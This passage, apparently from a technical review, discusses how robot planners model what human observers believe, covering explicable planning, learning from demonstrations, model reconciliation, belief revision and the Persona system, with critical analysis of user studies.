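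### One answer for many people

The case for using language models as proxies for human observers is mainly practical. A company could query one on the robot's first day, before anyone has labeled a plan, and again whenever the robot learned a new task. People can read the prompts and answers. A model can also draw on ordinary knowledge that designers forget to write down, such as that people dislike having a vacuum cleaner run at their feet, though GPT-3.5 often failed to apply that knowledge to an actual room.

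The most basic objection is that a robot deals with individuals, but a language model learns from the writing of millions of people. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) lists difficulty predicting individuals as a known weakness of language models as stand-ins for study participants, along with sensitivity to prompts and a bias toward positive answers.

Suppose 30% of people find Fetch's tucking odd. A proxy that always answers "expected" would be right about most people, but Fetch would never explain itself to those who needed it. A proxy that gives probabilities could do better. If confusing someone is five times as bad as telling them something they didn't need to hear, Fetch should explain whenever the probability of confusion is above 1 in 6. It would explain at 30%, but if the proxy's probabilities were as narrowly spread as GPT-3.5's and it estimated 10%, Fetch would stay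 silent.

A designer could add details about the person to the prompt, for example that she has worked with Fetch for a year, but someone has to supply those details. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers change with the description of the person, the wording of the question, the order of the options and the format of the reply. If swapping "yes" and "no" changes the verdict on Fetch's plan, the designer can't rely on that verdict to evaluate the plan.

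A language model may also have been trained on the papers that describe Fetch's tucking as puzzling. If asked whether an observer would be puzzled, it could repeat the researchers' assumption from memory, and the answer would look like insight into people.

### Testing a proxy against people

A claim about what people believe needs evidence from people, as *Executable Human Study Programs* also argues. A convincing test would compare the language model's judgments of a set of plans with those of participants who know only what typical users know. If the participants watch the robot, the model should get the robot's own description of the scene, not a summary tidied up by a researcher. The plans should be new, so that the model can't have read about them, and each should appear in several wordings.

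Researchers should compare the language model's answers with people's answers separately for each plan, and decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. Twenty people per plan are too few. If 70% of them find a plan expected, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 320 people. The researchers should also check how well one participant's answers predict another's. Where participants disagree, no single answer can match them all, so the researchers should judge the model on whether its probabilities match the share of participants who gave each answer.

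The comparison should also include a program that always answers "expected", which would have been about as accurate as the classifier in the warehouse study. A proxy is useful to the robot only if it beats this program on the steps that surprise people.

For model reconciliation, the test also has to include explanations. Researchers could ask some participants about Fetch's plan with no explanation, tell others that driving requires a tucked arm, and tell a third group only that it requires a lowered torso. The proxy should predict how the answers differ between the groups, including that the fact about the torso may be worse than no explanation. A company would have to repeat the test whenever it switched to a new language model, because the old results wouldn't apply to the new model.

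## How the model changes as the person watches the robot

The methods described so far estimate what someone believes at one moment, but people near a robot also learn by watching it. An observer who has spent a morning seeing Fetch tuck its arm before every drive probably expects the tuck, and a planner that still uses its original model of her would explain something she has already worked out. Dragan notes that people have to infer a robot's goals and other internal states, and that the robot's actions affect whether they infer them correctly.

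### One surprising action

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that Fetch can move without meeting any condition, and a 10% chance that its arm must be tucked first. Then Fetch picks up the block and tucks its arm.

If moving requires a tucked arm, Fetch has to tuck, so the action has a probability of 1. If it doesn't, tucking adds 1 to the cost of the plan. A noisily rational observer with $\beta = 3$, who compares only the plans with and without the tuck, gives the action a probability of $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.047. By Bayes' rule,

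$$P(\text{arm must be tucked} \mid \text{tuck}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.047} \approx 0.70$$

Her expectations for the next task change too:

| | Before | After one tuck | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that moving requires a tucked arm | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Probability that Fetch will tuck next time | 14% | 72% | 98% |

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the arm requirement would rise only to 29% after one tuck and 61% after two, because someone who expects robots to waste steps learns less from a step that looks wasted.

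The example leaves out the torso, which makes learning look easier than it is. An observer can see an action's effects but not its preconditions. The first time she watches the robot tuck its arm, she learns that tucking lowers the torso. If the robot then drives, she can't tell whether driving requires a tucked arm, a lowered torso, or both. She could stop being surprised by the tuck and still be wrong about the reason for it.

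### Choosing actions for later expectations

A planner can run this kind of update in advance. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that collects four valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route but doesn't know that it is sensitive to heat.

- The supervisor expects the order D, C, A, B, which takes the robot down a long corridor beside the fire.
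- The robot's lowest-cost order is C, D, A, B. It avoids the long corridor but uses a short passage near the fire to reach A.
- Hanni and Zhang's planner chooses C, D, B, A, which avoids both.

When the robot goes to C first, the supervisor may infer that it is avoiding the fire. She would then expect it to avoid the short passage as well, so the lowest-cost plan would confuse her again. The third plan has a slightly higher cost, but its later steps fit what she inferred.

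Hanni and Zhang represent her changing beliefs with a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which others, repeated for each time step. At step $t$,

1. the person sees the robot take action $a_t$;
2. she forms a temporary model $\bar{M}$ of the robot that would explain the action;
3. she combines it with her previous model $M'$ to get a new model $M$;
4. she uses $M$ to work out what she expects from the robot in the current situation.

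If $b^t(M)$ is the probability that she holds model $M$ after step $t$, the update is

$$b^t(M) \propto \sum_{M'} b^{t-1}(M') \sum_{\bar{M}} P(\bar{M})\, P(M \mid M', \bar{M}) \sum_{\bar{\pi}} P(\bar{\pi} \mid \bar{M})\, \delta(a_t, \bar{\pi})$$

The last sum measures how well $\bar{M}$ explains the action. It runs over plans whose cost is close to the lowest possible under $\bar{M}$, weights them by the noisily rational formula, and counts only those that begin with $a_t$, for which $\delta$ is 1.

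The term $P(M \mid M', \bar{M})$ determines how readily the person changes her model. If she always kept her previous model, nothing she saw would affect it. If she always adopted the temporary one, only the latest action would matter. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, but Hanni and Zhang don't report the values they used.

Before the robot moves, the planner can determine which actions the person would see under each candidate plan and compute her beliefs at every step. The plan's score is the probability that she would expect each step, averaged over all its steps. The planner maximizes this score minus a weighted cost.

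As written, the belief used to score a step already takes that step into account, so in the Fetch example the first tuck would score about 72% instead of 14%. The score therefore measures whether an action makes sense in hindsight more than whether the person expected it.

In BlocksWorld, Hanni and Zhang used 16 candidate models and carried the simulated person's beliefs over from one problem to the next. Across ten problems, the probability of the true robot model rose steadily but slowly, because most actions fitted at least one plan in every model. Noise in the observations slowed the rise further.

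### Sixty people and a taxi schedule

Hanni and Zhang also recruited 60 people online to monitor a taxi that had to bring four of eight guests to a convention center. Guests who were farther away paid double. Participants learned that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information, but traffic was heavy. Twenty people saw each schedule, one guest at a time. After each guest, they reported whether they thought traffic was light or heavy.

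| Schedule | Distant guests | Payoff | Explicability score | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 2 of 4 | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Explicable, assuming fixed beliefs | 4 of 4 | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Active explicable | 1 of 4 | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

In the active explicable schedule, the taxi picked up a distant guest first and then three nearby ones, and participants inferred that it was avoiding traffic. They also reported a lower workload than people who saw the highest-payoff schedule (p = 0.016). The difference in workload between the active explicable and explicable schedules (p = 0.064) was significant only at the lenient 10% level that the researchers chose.

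The study is good evidence that people revise their beliefs during a plan, though asking them about traffic after every guest probably encouraged them to. It is weaker evidence that they found the active schedule unsurprising, because the explicability scores came from the planner's own formula and the reported measures covered only traffic beliefs and workload.

The schedule with the highest score also left people with a false belief. The planner chose the active schedule because its payoff was much better. If cost had carried little weight, it would have chosen the schedule that convinced people the roads were clear.

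### What someone misses in another room

Hanni and Zhang assume that the person sees every action, but someone who leaves the room can miss some. Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse builds planners that track what a person could have seen. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) divide facts into observable and inferrable ones. Anyone in the right place can check an observable fact, such as the position of a cup. A person can know an inferrable fact, such as whether the coffee contains sugar, only from seeing the action that caused it.

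The planner keeps one description of the true situation and another of what the person believes. Unless the robot tells her something, her beliefs change in three ways:

- when she acts, she learns the effects of her action;
- when she is in the same place as the robot throughout its action, she learns all the effects of that action;
- when she enters a place, she learns every observable fact about it.

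In one example, a person and a robot cook pasta together. The robot salts the water and turns on the stove, and the person adds the pasta once both are done. The pasta is in the next room.

| Event | True situation | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves to get the pasta | Stove off, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| The robot turns on the stove and adds salt | Stove on, salt added | Stove off, no salt |
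| She comes back | Stove on, salt added | Stove on, no salt |

Without a message, she would wait for the robot to add salt, and the robot would wait for her to add the pasta. The planner compares the actions she would consider possible with those that actually are. When they differ, it searches for the smallest set of facts that removes the difference. Here the planner has the robot mention the salt but not the stove, which she can see.

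Favier and colleagues tested the planner on this task and a box-packing task, with 512 starting situations for each. In 448 of them, the person began with at least one false belief. An earlier version, which assumed that everyone notices every action, produced a workable plan 21.8% of the time on average. The new version always did, and about 62% of its plans included a message.

No people took part, so the perfect score shows only that the plans work if people's beliefs change as the rules predict, and they often won't. In the paper's coffee example, a man at the table isn't paying attention when the robot adds the sugar, but the rule about being in the same place would count him as having noticed. The rules also don't cover what people learn from seeing that something is missing. If someone wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen, looking around the kitchen doesn't correct her belief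 in the model, because the model has no fact for "the pasta is not here".

The 2022 planner also treats the person as certain of whatever she believes, but someone returning to a kitchen might wonder what the robot has done. The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) keeps a set of situations that she considers possible. In the paper's example, a person and a robot sort cubes into two boxes, and all the cubes from one table must end up in the same box. While she is at the other table getting a cube, the robot may put a red cube in either box or do nothing, so the set grows to include all three possibilities.

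When she returns, the planner discards the situations she can rule out. She can see where the red cube is if the boxes are transparent, but if they are opaque, she knows only that it has left the table. The robot can tell her which box the cube is in or wait for her to ask. It can also wait until she is watching to place another cube from the same table in the right box, which shows her where the red cube is without speech.

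The Toulouse planners track beliefs about the world and assume that the person knows how the robot's actions work. Hanni and Zhang's planner instead assumes that she sees everything but may misunderstand how the actions work. Someone watching Fetch could have both problems if she doesn't know what driving requires and was next door when Fetch tucked its arm.

The 2022 planner also assumes that the robot always knows the true situation and what the person has done, but a robot with an ordinary camera knows less. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) compares how well logical rules and language models estimate what a person knows when the robot can see only part of the scene. Both methods largely held up under low visibility, though their overall performance could be better. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*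 (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to a person and a robot moving through a household, in simulation and on a real robot.

### Demonstrations that teach the robot's objective

A robot that can predict how people learn from watching it can choose what to show them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, looked for examples of driving that would teach people how a self-driving car trades safety against efficiency. An example on an empty road teaches little because cautious and aggressive cars behave alike there, while a merge next to another car teaches much more.

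The car's objective is a weighted sum of features such as acceleration and distance to other cars. If $\theta$ is a candidate set of weights and $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$ are the trajectories a person has seen, her belief is

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Huang and colleagues compared different assumptions about $P(\xi \mid \theta)$. An exact learner sets it to 1 if the trajectory is optimal for $\theta$ and to 0 otherwise, so she rules out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different trajectory. She needed only one well-chosen example to identify the car's objective. An approximate learner either keeps every $\theta$ whose optimal trajectory is close enough to the one she saw, or gives each $\theta$ a lower probability the farther its optimal trajectory is from the one she saw. The researchers measured closeness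 by reward, by physical distance and by strategy, such as merging ahead of a car or behind it.

They showed 191 people examples chosen for one of these learners and analyzed the 161 who passed an attention check. In each of six new situations, participants picked the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence. Examples chosen for an approximate learner who keeps physically close trajectories worked best, and significantly better than the single example for the exact learner (p = 0.025). But most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers also picked the best of five models after seeing the results, so the p-value overstates the evidence. That model's advantage over typical random examples could have been chance (p = 0.23).

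People also overgeneralized in a way none of the models predicted. Those who had seen the car use only one of two strategies tended to think it always used that one, and they did worse on the other strategy than people who had seen neither. The researchers therefore added examples until every strategy appeared, and this version did beat the random examples (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). By the same logic, someone who has only seen Fetch tuck its arm before driving may think it always does. Fetch could correct this by showing her a drive that starts with its arm already tucked.

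### Updating the estimate from test answers

Huang and colleagues' method picks all its examples in advance, so it can't respond when someone draws the wrong conclusion. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) have the robot test the learner along the way. Their delivery robot treats crossing mud as three times as bad as taking one action. It first takes two extra actions to avoid some mud, which shows that mud is at least twice as bad as an action. The learner might now think the robot would take any detour to avoid mud, so it next drives straight through mud that would take four extra actions to avoid. Then it asks the learner to predict its route in a new situation.

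The robot estimates the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of weighted candidate beliefs. Every demonstration divides the candidates into those that fit it and those that don't. The filter treats the candidates that fit as equally plausible and reduces the weight of the others exponentially with their distance from the dividing line. A wrong answer on a test also divides the candidates, based on what the learner appears not to have understood. If the answers contradict the estimate badly enough, the filter resets.

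The study had 206 participants and compared three ways of teaching, each with the same median number of demonstrations and tests:

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| The same, plus tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| The same, plus further demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

Regret is the reward lost by following a participant's predicted route instead of the best one. The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), mostly on the harder of two tasks. A version with tests and feedback but no further instruction did not differ significantly from either. The full method added both practice on missed points and an updated estimate of beliefs, so it's unclear from this study how much of the gain came from the estimate. A fair test would include another group that gets the same remedial practice,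 chosen without the particle filter.

Participants' own ratings of how well they understood the robot didn't differ between the methods. A robot that asked people whether they understood, without testing them, would have missed the improvement.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) found in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that tailoring demonstrations to what someone currently expects improved people's predictions in difficult situations but made them worse in easy ones. The 2024 paper suggests that the lessons moved past the early points too quickly.

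These methods assume that people work out a robot's objective from its behavior instead of copying what they saw. In a small study, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 25 people explain their predictions and grouped the participants by the kind of reasoning they used most. The assumption fit 15 of them, who mainly talked about costs and trade-offs. Two mainly imitated earlier examples, and the other eight mostly restated the task, said how confident or confused they were, or fitted no category.

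Narayan also tested whether people retained what they learned. Of 39 participants, 30 came back after 24 to 36 hours for a second test. People who had explained their reasoning or corrected a robot's mistakes seemed to retain more than the others, but the differences were not significant.

### When people and robots keep meeting

Over many encounters, people's behavior changes along with their beliefs. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that planners with a fixed model of how people respond work for the first few encounters and then fail. A driver may slow down the first few times an autonomous car merges in front of her, and later speed up to block it. The researchers built a planner that models this adaptation and tested it on 11 people with a drone and 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more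 than 25 interactions, the planner kept its influence on people better than earlier methods did.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) separate beliefs that change slowly from reactions that change quickly. Their car estimates how defensive the other driver thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how she is currently weighing progress against safety. The first estimate shifts gradually over many merges and influences the second. For example, if she thinks the car always gives way, she is more likely to cut it off.

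This creates a problem for explicable planning, because a car that does what people expect is easier to exploit. To counter this, earlier controllers for repeated encounters made the car deliberately unpredictable, which reduced people's trust. Mun and colleagues penalize the planner both for seeming too easy to exploit and for behaving erratically. They report significantly higher trust than with controllers designed only to influence people, with comparable task performance. In a demonstration with real vehicles, the human driver yielded throughout ten repeated merges.

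An encounter in these studies can be as short as one merge, so even 25 of them are weak evidence about months of working together. Most of the other evidence comes from a single sitting. Hanni and Zhang's participants watched four pickups, and Lee and colleagues' 2024 lessons had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests for one task and 22 for the other. Narayan's study added one more session a day later. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, a 2026 study of blind people using a navigation robot, covered three sessions over three weeks. It notes that most evaluations of navigation aids last a few hours at most.

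Robots in public places run for longer, but researchers rarely follow the same people. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of these robots look at isolated encounters or pool data from different users. Pooled data could show that surprise at Fetch's tuck declines over a month, but not whether it declines because individuals learned to expect the tuck or because the people it puzzled stopped coming.

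The robot may also change during that month. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that people watching a robot learn a task keep revising their ideas about what it knows and how it learns. If a software update let Fetch drive safely with its arm out, the people who had watched it longest would be the most surprised.

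## How the model changes after the person is told something

A robot can also change what someone believes by telling her something. If she only watches Fetch tuck its arm, she has to work out the reason, whereas a message can state it. Before the robot speaks, its planner needs to predict what she will believe afterward, and in most work on model reconciliation, it does this the same way.

### The assumption of exact adoption

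In the condition for model reconciliation, $\mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}$ stands for the person's model after an explanation. The standard assumption is that she adopts exactly the stated facts and changes nothing else. Sreedharan and colleagues' expectation-aware planner treats each message as an action in the robot's plan. The action switches one of the observer's beliefs on or off and never fails.

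This assumption makes planning simpler, because each explanation leads to a single model that the planner can check. But it leaves out several things people do. Suppose Fetch tells the observer that moving requires a tucked arm:

| What she does | Example | Does tucking make sense to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieves the message | She has seen a similar robot drive with its arm out | No |
| Misunderstands it | She thinks "tucked" means holding the block close, which Fetch already does | No |
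| Forgets it | She accepts the fact on Monday and expects the three-step plan again on Friday | Only for a while |
| Infers more than she heard | She concludes that Fetch tips over easily and must lower its torso too | No, because she now expects a crouch as well |
| Revises other beliefs | She starts to doubt that Fetch can pick up a block without some preparation | Perhaps not, because the whole plan may look unworkable |

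Inference is especially awkward for a planner because a true belief about the torso spoils the explanation, as in the earlier example. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) also mention that the person may negotiate and try to correct the robot's model instead of her own.

The early user studies couldn't test the assumption. When participants in Chakraborti and colleagues' rescue game asked for an explanation, the game showed it as changes to their own map. They could judge the route with the correction in front of them, which is easier than revising a belief after hearing a sentence.

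Designers can account for some inferences by listing them as rules. For example, the expectation-aware planner might include a rule that when the robot opens a door, the commander also concludes that the door was unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest restricting such rules so that the robot doesn't expect her to reason back through the whole plan. A labeling model, as in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, needs no such list because it learns the effects of messages from people's reactions.

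### How people resolve contradictions

Explanations often contradict something the listener believes. Theories of belief revision, which describe how beliefs should change in such cases, have mostly followed a principle of minimalism, which is to give up as little as possible. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow this principle.

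In one problem, participants read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that Alice was worried. They then learned that Alice had no trouble concentrating. They could resolve the contradiction by giving up the rule about worried people or the fact about Alice. Giving up the rule loses more information, because the rule also applies to everyone else.

In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such contradictions in their own words. The researchers could classify 499 of the explanations, and 83% of those implied dropping or changing a rule, often by naming an exception (for example, that Alice copes well with worry). In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations of this kind and reported which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The researchers classified 86% of these revisions as non-minimal.

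The label "non-minimal" makes the results sound stronger than they are. In these two experiments, it mostly means that someone changed a rule rather than a fact, and Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that a standard theory of belief revision accepts either choice. The second experiment also steered people toward changing the rule, because every explanation named an exception to it and the instructions described the source as trustworthy.

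The third experiment, with 60 more people, is a better test because the researchers counted changes. They replaced each general rule with several specific ones. For example, four rules stated that sugary orange juice gives Tom energy, that it gives Sarah energy, and that cola gives each of them energy. Participants then learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders.

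| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Responses with more changes than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two sets, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two sets, both contradicted | At most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

The extra changes may be sensible. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so the explanation supports changing two rules even though the contradiction requires changing only one. But the averages don't show which rules people changed. Someone who also gave up the rule about Sarah and cola would have gone further than the explanation justifies.

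The experiments provide little evidence about disbelief or forgetting, because the instructions presented the contradicting fact as true and participants responded to each problem as soon as they had read it.

### Short messages with large effects

These studies are evidence against assuming that a short message changes the listener's beliefs only slightly, but they are not a reason to avoid short explanations.

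Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 paper gives an accidental example by printing Fetch's explanation as a fact about moving from location 1 to location 2. Someone who adopted exactly this fact would still expect Fetch to drive back with its arm out. Hardly anyone would interpret the explanation so narrowly, and the paper's experiments use facts about actions in general.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, propose a formal account that allows larger changes. Their method adds the explanation to the person's beliefs, then removes enough beliefs to restore consistency. It can remove more than the minimum, but the fact that needed explaining must still follow from the beliefs that remain.

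For example, someone believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. She then learns that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. She can make an exception for Charlie, or she can drop the rule and also stop expecting Diana to have insomnia. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure each change as the share of all her conclusions, from before or after the change, that differ. Making the exception changes three of six conclusions, and dropping the rule changes four of six.

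Vasileiou and Yeoh's method permits both outcomes but doesn't predict which one a given person will choose. They say the choice depends on the person's earlier beliefs, skepticism and openness to new information, and they leave that question to future work. A planner could use the method to list the models someone might end up with, but it would need another source for the probability of each.

Even rough probabilities could change which explanation is best. Suppose the observer retains each fact she hears with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that if she retains the fact about the arm, she infers with probability $q$ that the torso must be lowered too.

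- The short explanation, that moving requires a tucked arm, works with probability $0.9(1-q)$.
- The longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, works with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. She has to retain both facts, but inferring the arm requirement as well does no harm.

The longer explanation is the better choice if $q$ is above 10%. A planner that assumes exact adoption would always choose the shorter one. Explanations of equal length may not be interchangeable, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent updates differently.

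### Persona and partial belief

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, drop the assumption that people fully accept what they hear. Their system, Persona, estimates how probable a person thinks each possible model is, and updates the estimate after every argument (a claim and its supporting premises) in a dialogue.

If $p$ is the probability the person gives to argument $A$, the update is

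$$P_t(m) = \begin{cases} p \cdot \dfrac{P_{t-1}(m)}{\sum_{m' \models A} P_{t-1}(m')} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m \\[2ex] (1-p) \cdot \dfrac{P_{t-1}(m)}{\sum_{m' \not\models A} P_{t-1}(m')} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The models in which the argument holds receive a total weight of $p$, and the others share $1-p$. Within each group, the models keep their relative weights.

The paper's first worked example has eight models with a probability of 0.125 each, and an argument that holds in two of them. It is abstract, but it fits the eight models that Fetch's observer might consider if Fetch gives the longer explanation, because both of its facts are true in exactly two of the eight. The person gives the argument a probability of 0.67, so each of the two models rises to

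$$0.67 \times \frac{0.125}{0.125 + 0.125} = 0.335$$

and each of the other six falls to 0.055.

Tang and colleagues call this update Bayesian, but philosophers call it Jeffrey conditioning. It differs from the earlier example, where an observer learned from Fetch's actions and her prior beliefs affected how probable the arm requirement became. In Persona, the total probability for the argument becomes $p$ whatever it was before. If someone had given the two models a combined 90% and then rated the argument at 67%, their total would fall to 67%.

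Recent arguments therefore have a strong effect. In the paper's next step, the person replies with a counterargument and gives it a probability of 0.9. The probability of each of the first two models, in which the counterargument doesn't hold, drops from 0.335 to 0.038. This is reasonable if she has changed her mind, but less so if her rating reflects only how convincing the latest argument sounded.

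When $p$ is 1, all the weight goes to models that contain the stated facts, as exact adoption requires. Whether her other beliefs change depends on the starting probabilities. Tang and colleagues start with equal ones, in which case hearing about Fetch's arm has no effect on what the observer thinks about its torso. But suppose she starts with these probabilities:

| What she thinks moving requires | Before | After the message about the arm, with $p = 0.9$ |
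|---|---|---|
| A tucked arm and a lowered torso | 20% | 72% |
| A tucked arm only | 5% | 18% |
| A lowered torso only | 5% | 1% |
| Neither | 70% | 9% |

The probability she gives to the torso requirement rises from 25% to 73%, although Fetch never mentioned the torso. The same update can therefore represent inferences that go beyond the message, if someone supplies starting probabilities that link the two beliefs.

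### What a stated confidence means

Persona gets $p$ by asking people how confident they are in an argument. It doesn't take their answers at face value, because prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tang and colleagues link the stated confidence $\sigma$ to $p$ with a curve that has two parameters:

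$$\sigma = \begin{cases} s + (1-s)(2p-1)^r & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ s - s(1-2p)^r & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $s$ is the confidence a person states when she thinks an argument is as likely to be true as false. The parameter $r$ controls how strongly the curve bends. When $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, stated confidence equals the probability.

In the worked example, the person states a confidence of 0.6. With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1.5$, solving the equation for $p$ gives

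$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.6 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}\right)^{1/1.5} \approx 0.67$$

If her $s$ were 0.7, the same answer would mean a probability of only about 0.36. An answer of 0.6 can therefore count for or against an argument, depending on who gives it.

Fitting the curve requires people to rank the possible models. Persona tries nine values of $s$ and eight of $r$, and keeps the pair whose predicted rankings best match those the person gave in earlier rounds. Tang and colleagues' 2024 system used a curve with one parameter and applied it only to people's trust in the software's arguments. It used people's certainty about their own arguments without adjusting it.

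### An argument about a venue

To test Persona, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 184. Participants talked with an AI assistant called Blitzcrank about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company's team-building event. In each of up to five rounds,

1. Blitzcrank made an argument about the venue;
2. the participant rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale;
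3. they chose one of three counterarguments, each with its own confidence level;
4. they ranked four perspectives on the venue, which served as the possible models.

The researchers compared Persona with two simpler versions. One used the same $s$ and $r$ for everyone, and the other used the plain update without the curve. They also adapted two older methods that give zero probability to any model in which the latest argument doesn't hold. One of them also rules out models in which an opposing argument holds.

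The table shows how often each method's ranking correlated with the participant's at 0.75 or higher. Each round's parameters came from the rounds before it.

| Round | Persona | Shared parameters | Plain update | Full acceptance | Full acceptance, opposing arguments ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 39.1% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
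| 5 | 46.7% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

With four items and no ties, a correlation this high means the two rankings are identical or differ only in the order of two adjacent items. A random ranking would do this well 17% of the time. Persona clearly beat chance, but in round 4 about 18% of its rankings had a correlation below −0.25 with the participant's, so they were closer to the reverse of the participant's ranking than to the ranking itself.

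Persona's advantage over its simpler versions is small. In round 4, it reached the 0.75 mark for about 75 people, compared with 70 for the plain update (p = 0.047) and 62 for shared parameters (p = 0.010). In round 5, neither difference was significant (p = 0.426 and p = 0.640). Persona was also no better than the plain update at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments (p = 0.569). That task is closer to what a robot needs to do after stating a fact.

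Allowing for partial belief seems to matter more than fitting a curve to each person. Even the plain update did significantly better than both full-acceptance methods in every round. However, participants had to pick a counterargument each time, which made full acceptance unlikely.

The study also lacks an obvious comparison with a program that predicts each participant will repeat their previous ranking, which Persona already uses to fit its parameters. If people rarely changed their rankings, this program might do as well as Persona or better.

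### From a venue to a robot

Applying Persona to Fetch would require several assumptions that the study didn't test, including that people treat a robot's statements about itself like arguments about a venue. Participants could reasonably disagree with Blitzcrank about whether a venue suits an event, since that is partly a matter of taste. But there is a correct answer to whether Fetch must tuck its arm, and most people would probably expect Fetch's software to contain it. Exact adoption would be a good approximation if people simply believed the message, because $p$ would be close to 1. If they distrusted the robot, a curve fitted to opinions about venues might not describe their doubts.

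People would also supply the data. Participants ranked four perspectives, but even Fetch's small example has eight possible models, and an observer might struggle to rank eight combinations of preconditions and effects. Parameters learned from three rounds also predicted round 4 significantly better than those learned from one or two. If someone asked Fetch only one question, it would have no earlier rounds to learn from, so it would have to rely on the plain update or on parameters learned from other people.

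Persona also assumes that the person and the robot share a vocabulary and that a list of possible models already exists. Tang and colleagues leave the translation between ordinary language and logic to future work. Someone who misunderstands "tucked" could fully trust the message, and Persona would still record that she believes the right fact.

The robot would also need a way to use Persona's probabilities to choose explanations, and Tang and colleagues leave applications to planning for later too. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) may help, because it defines model-reconciling explanations for a human model made up of beliefs with probabilities. Persona could supply those probabilities, and the robot could compare explanations by how much each would raise the observer's probability for the fact in question.

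## What goes wrong when the human model is wrong

A robot can update its estimate of someone's beliefs after every action and message and still be wrong. The planner can't detect the error because it checks each plan and explanation against that same estimate. The consequences depend on which beliefs the robot has misjudged and how it uses the estimate.

### Conforming to an expectation nobody has

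Suppose a rescue robot can reach its goal through a short corridor at a cost of 7 or a long one at a cost of 10. The robot knows that the rubble blocking the short corridor is gone, but thinks its commander believes it is still there. It therefore takes the long corridor, which its planner rates as exactly what she expects. But she has seen a crew clear the short one, so the best plan in her model costs 7 and the long route looks like a detour. The robot's route costs 3 more than the short one and causes the kind of surprise the robot was trying to avoid. If it had ignored her beliefs, it would have taken the short corridor, as she expected.

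The robot's estimate was once right but went out of date. Hanni and Zhang point out that the standard definition of explicable planning keeps the human model fixed, which can lead to this kind of error. The waste can be much larger than 3 units. On the maps in Chakraborti and colleagues' study, conforming to the participant's map nearly tripled the average plan cost. A robot would have incurred that extra cost needlessly if the participant had already heard about the changes.

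The detour, which the robot took because its model of the commander was wrong, may also mislead her about the building. She could reasonably assume that the robot has better information about the building than she does, and conclude that the short corridor has collapsed again. She might then send a second team the long way round.

### An explanation meant for someone else

In the original Fetch example, the robot explains that moving requires a tucked arm. Another observer may already know that moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso. She expects Fetch to pick up the block, tuck, crouch, move and put the block down. Fetch's plan has no crouch, so she thinks it will fail. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm doesn't help, because she needs to know that tucking also lowers the torso.

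The table shows what happens if Fetch gives the same explanation to observers with each of the eight models described earlier.

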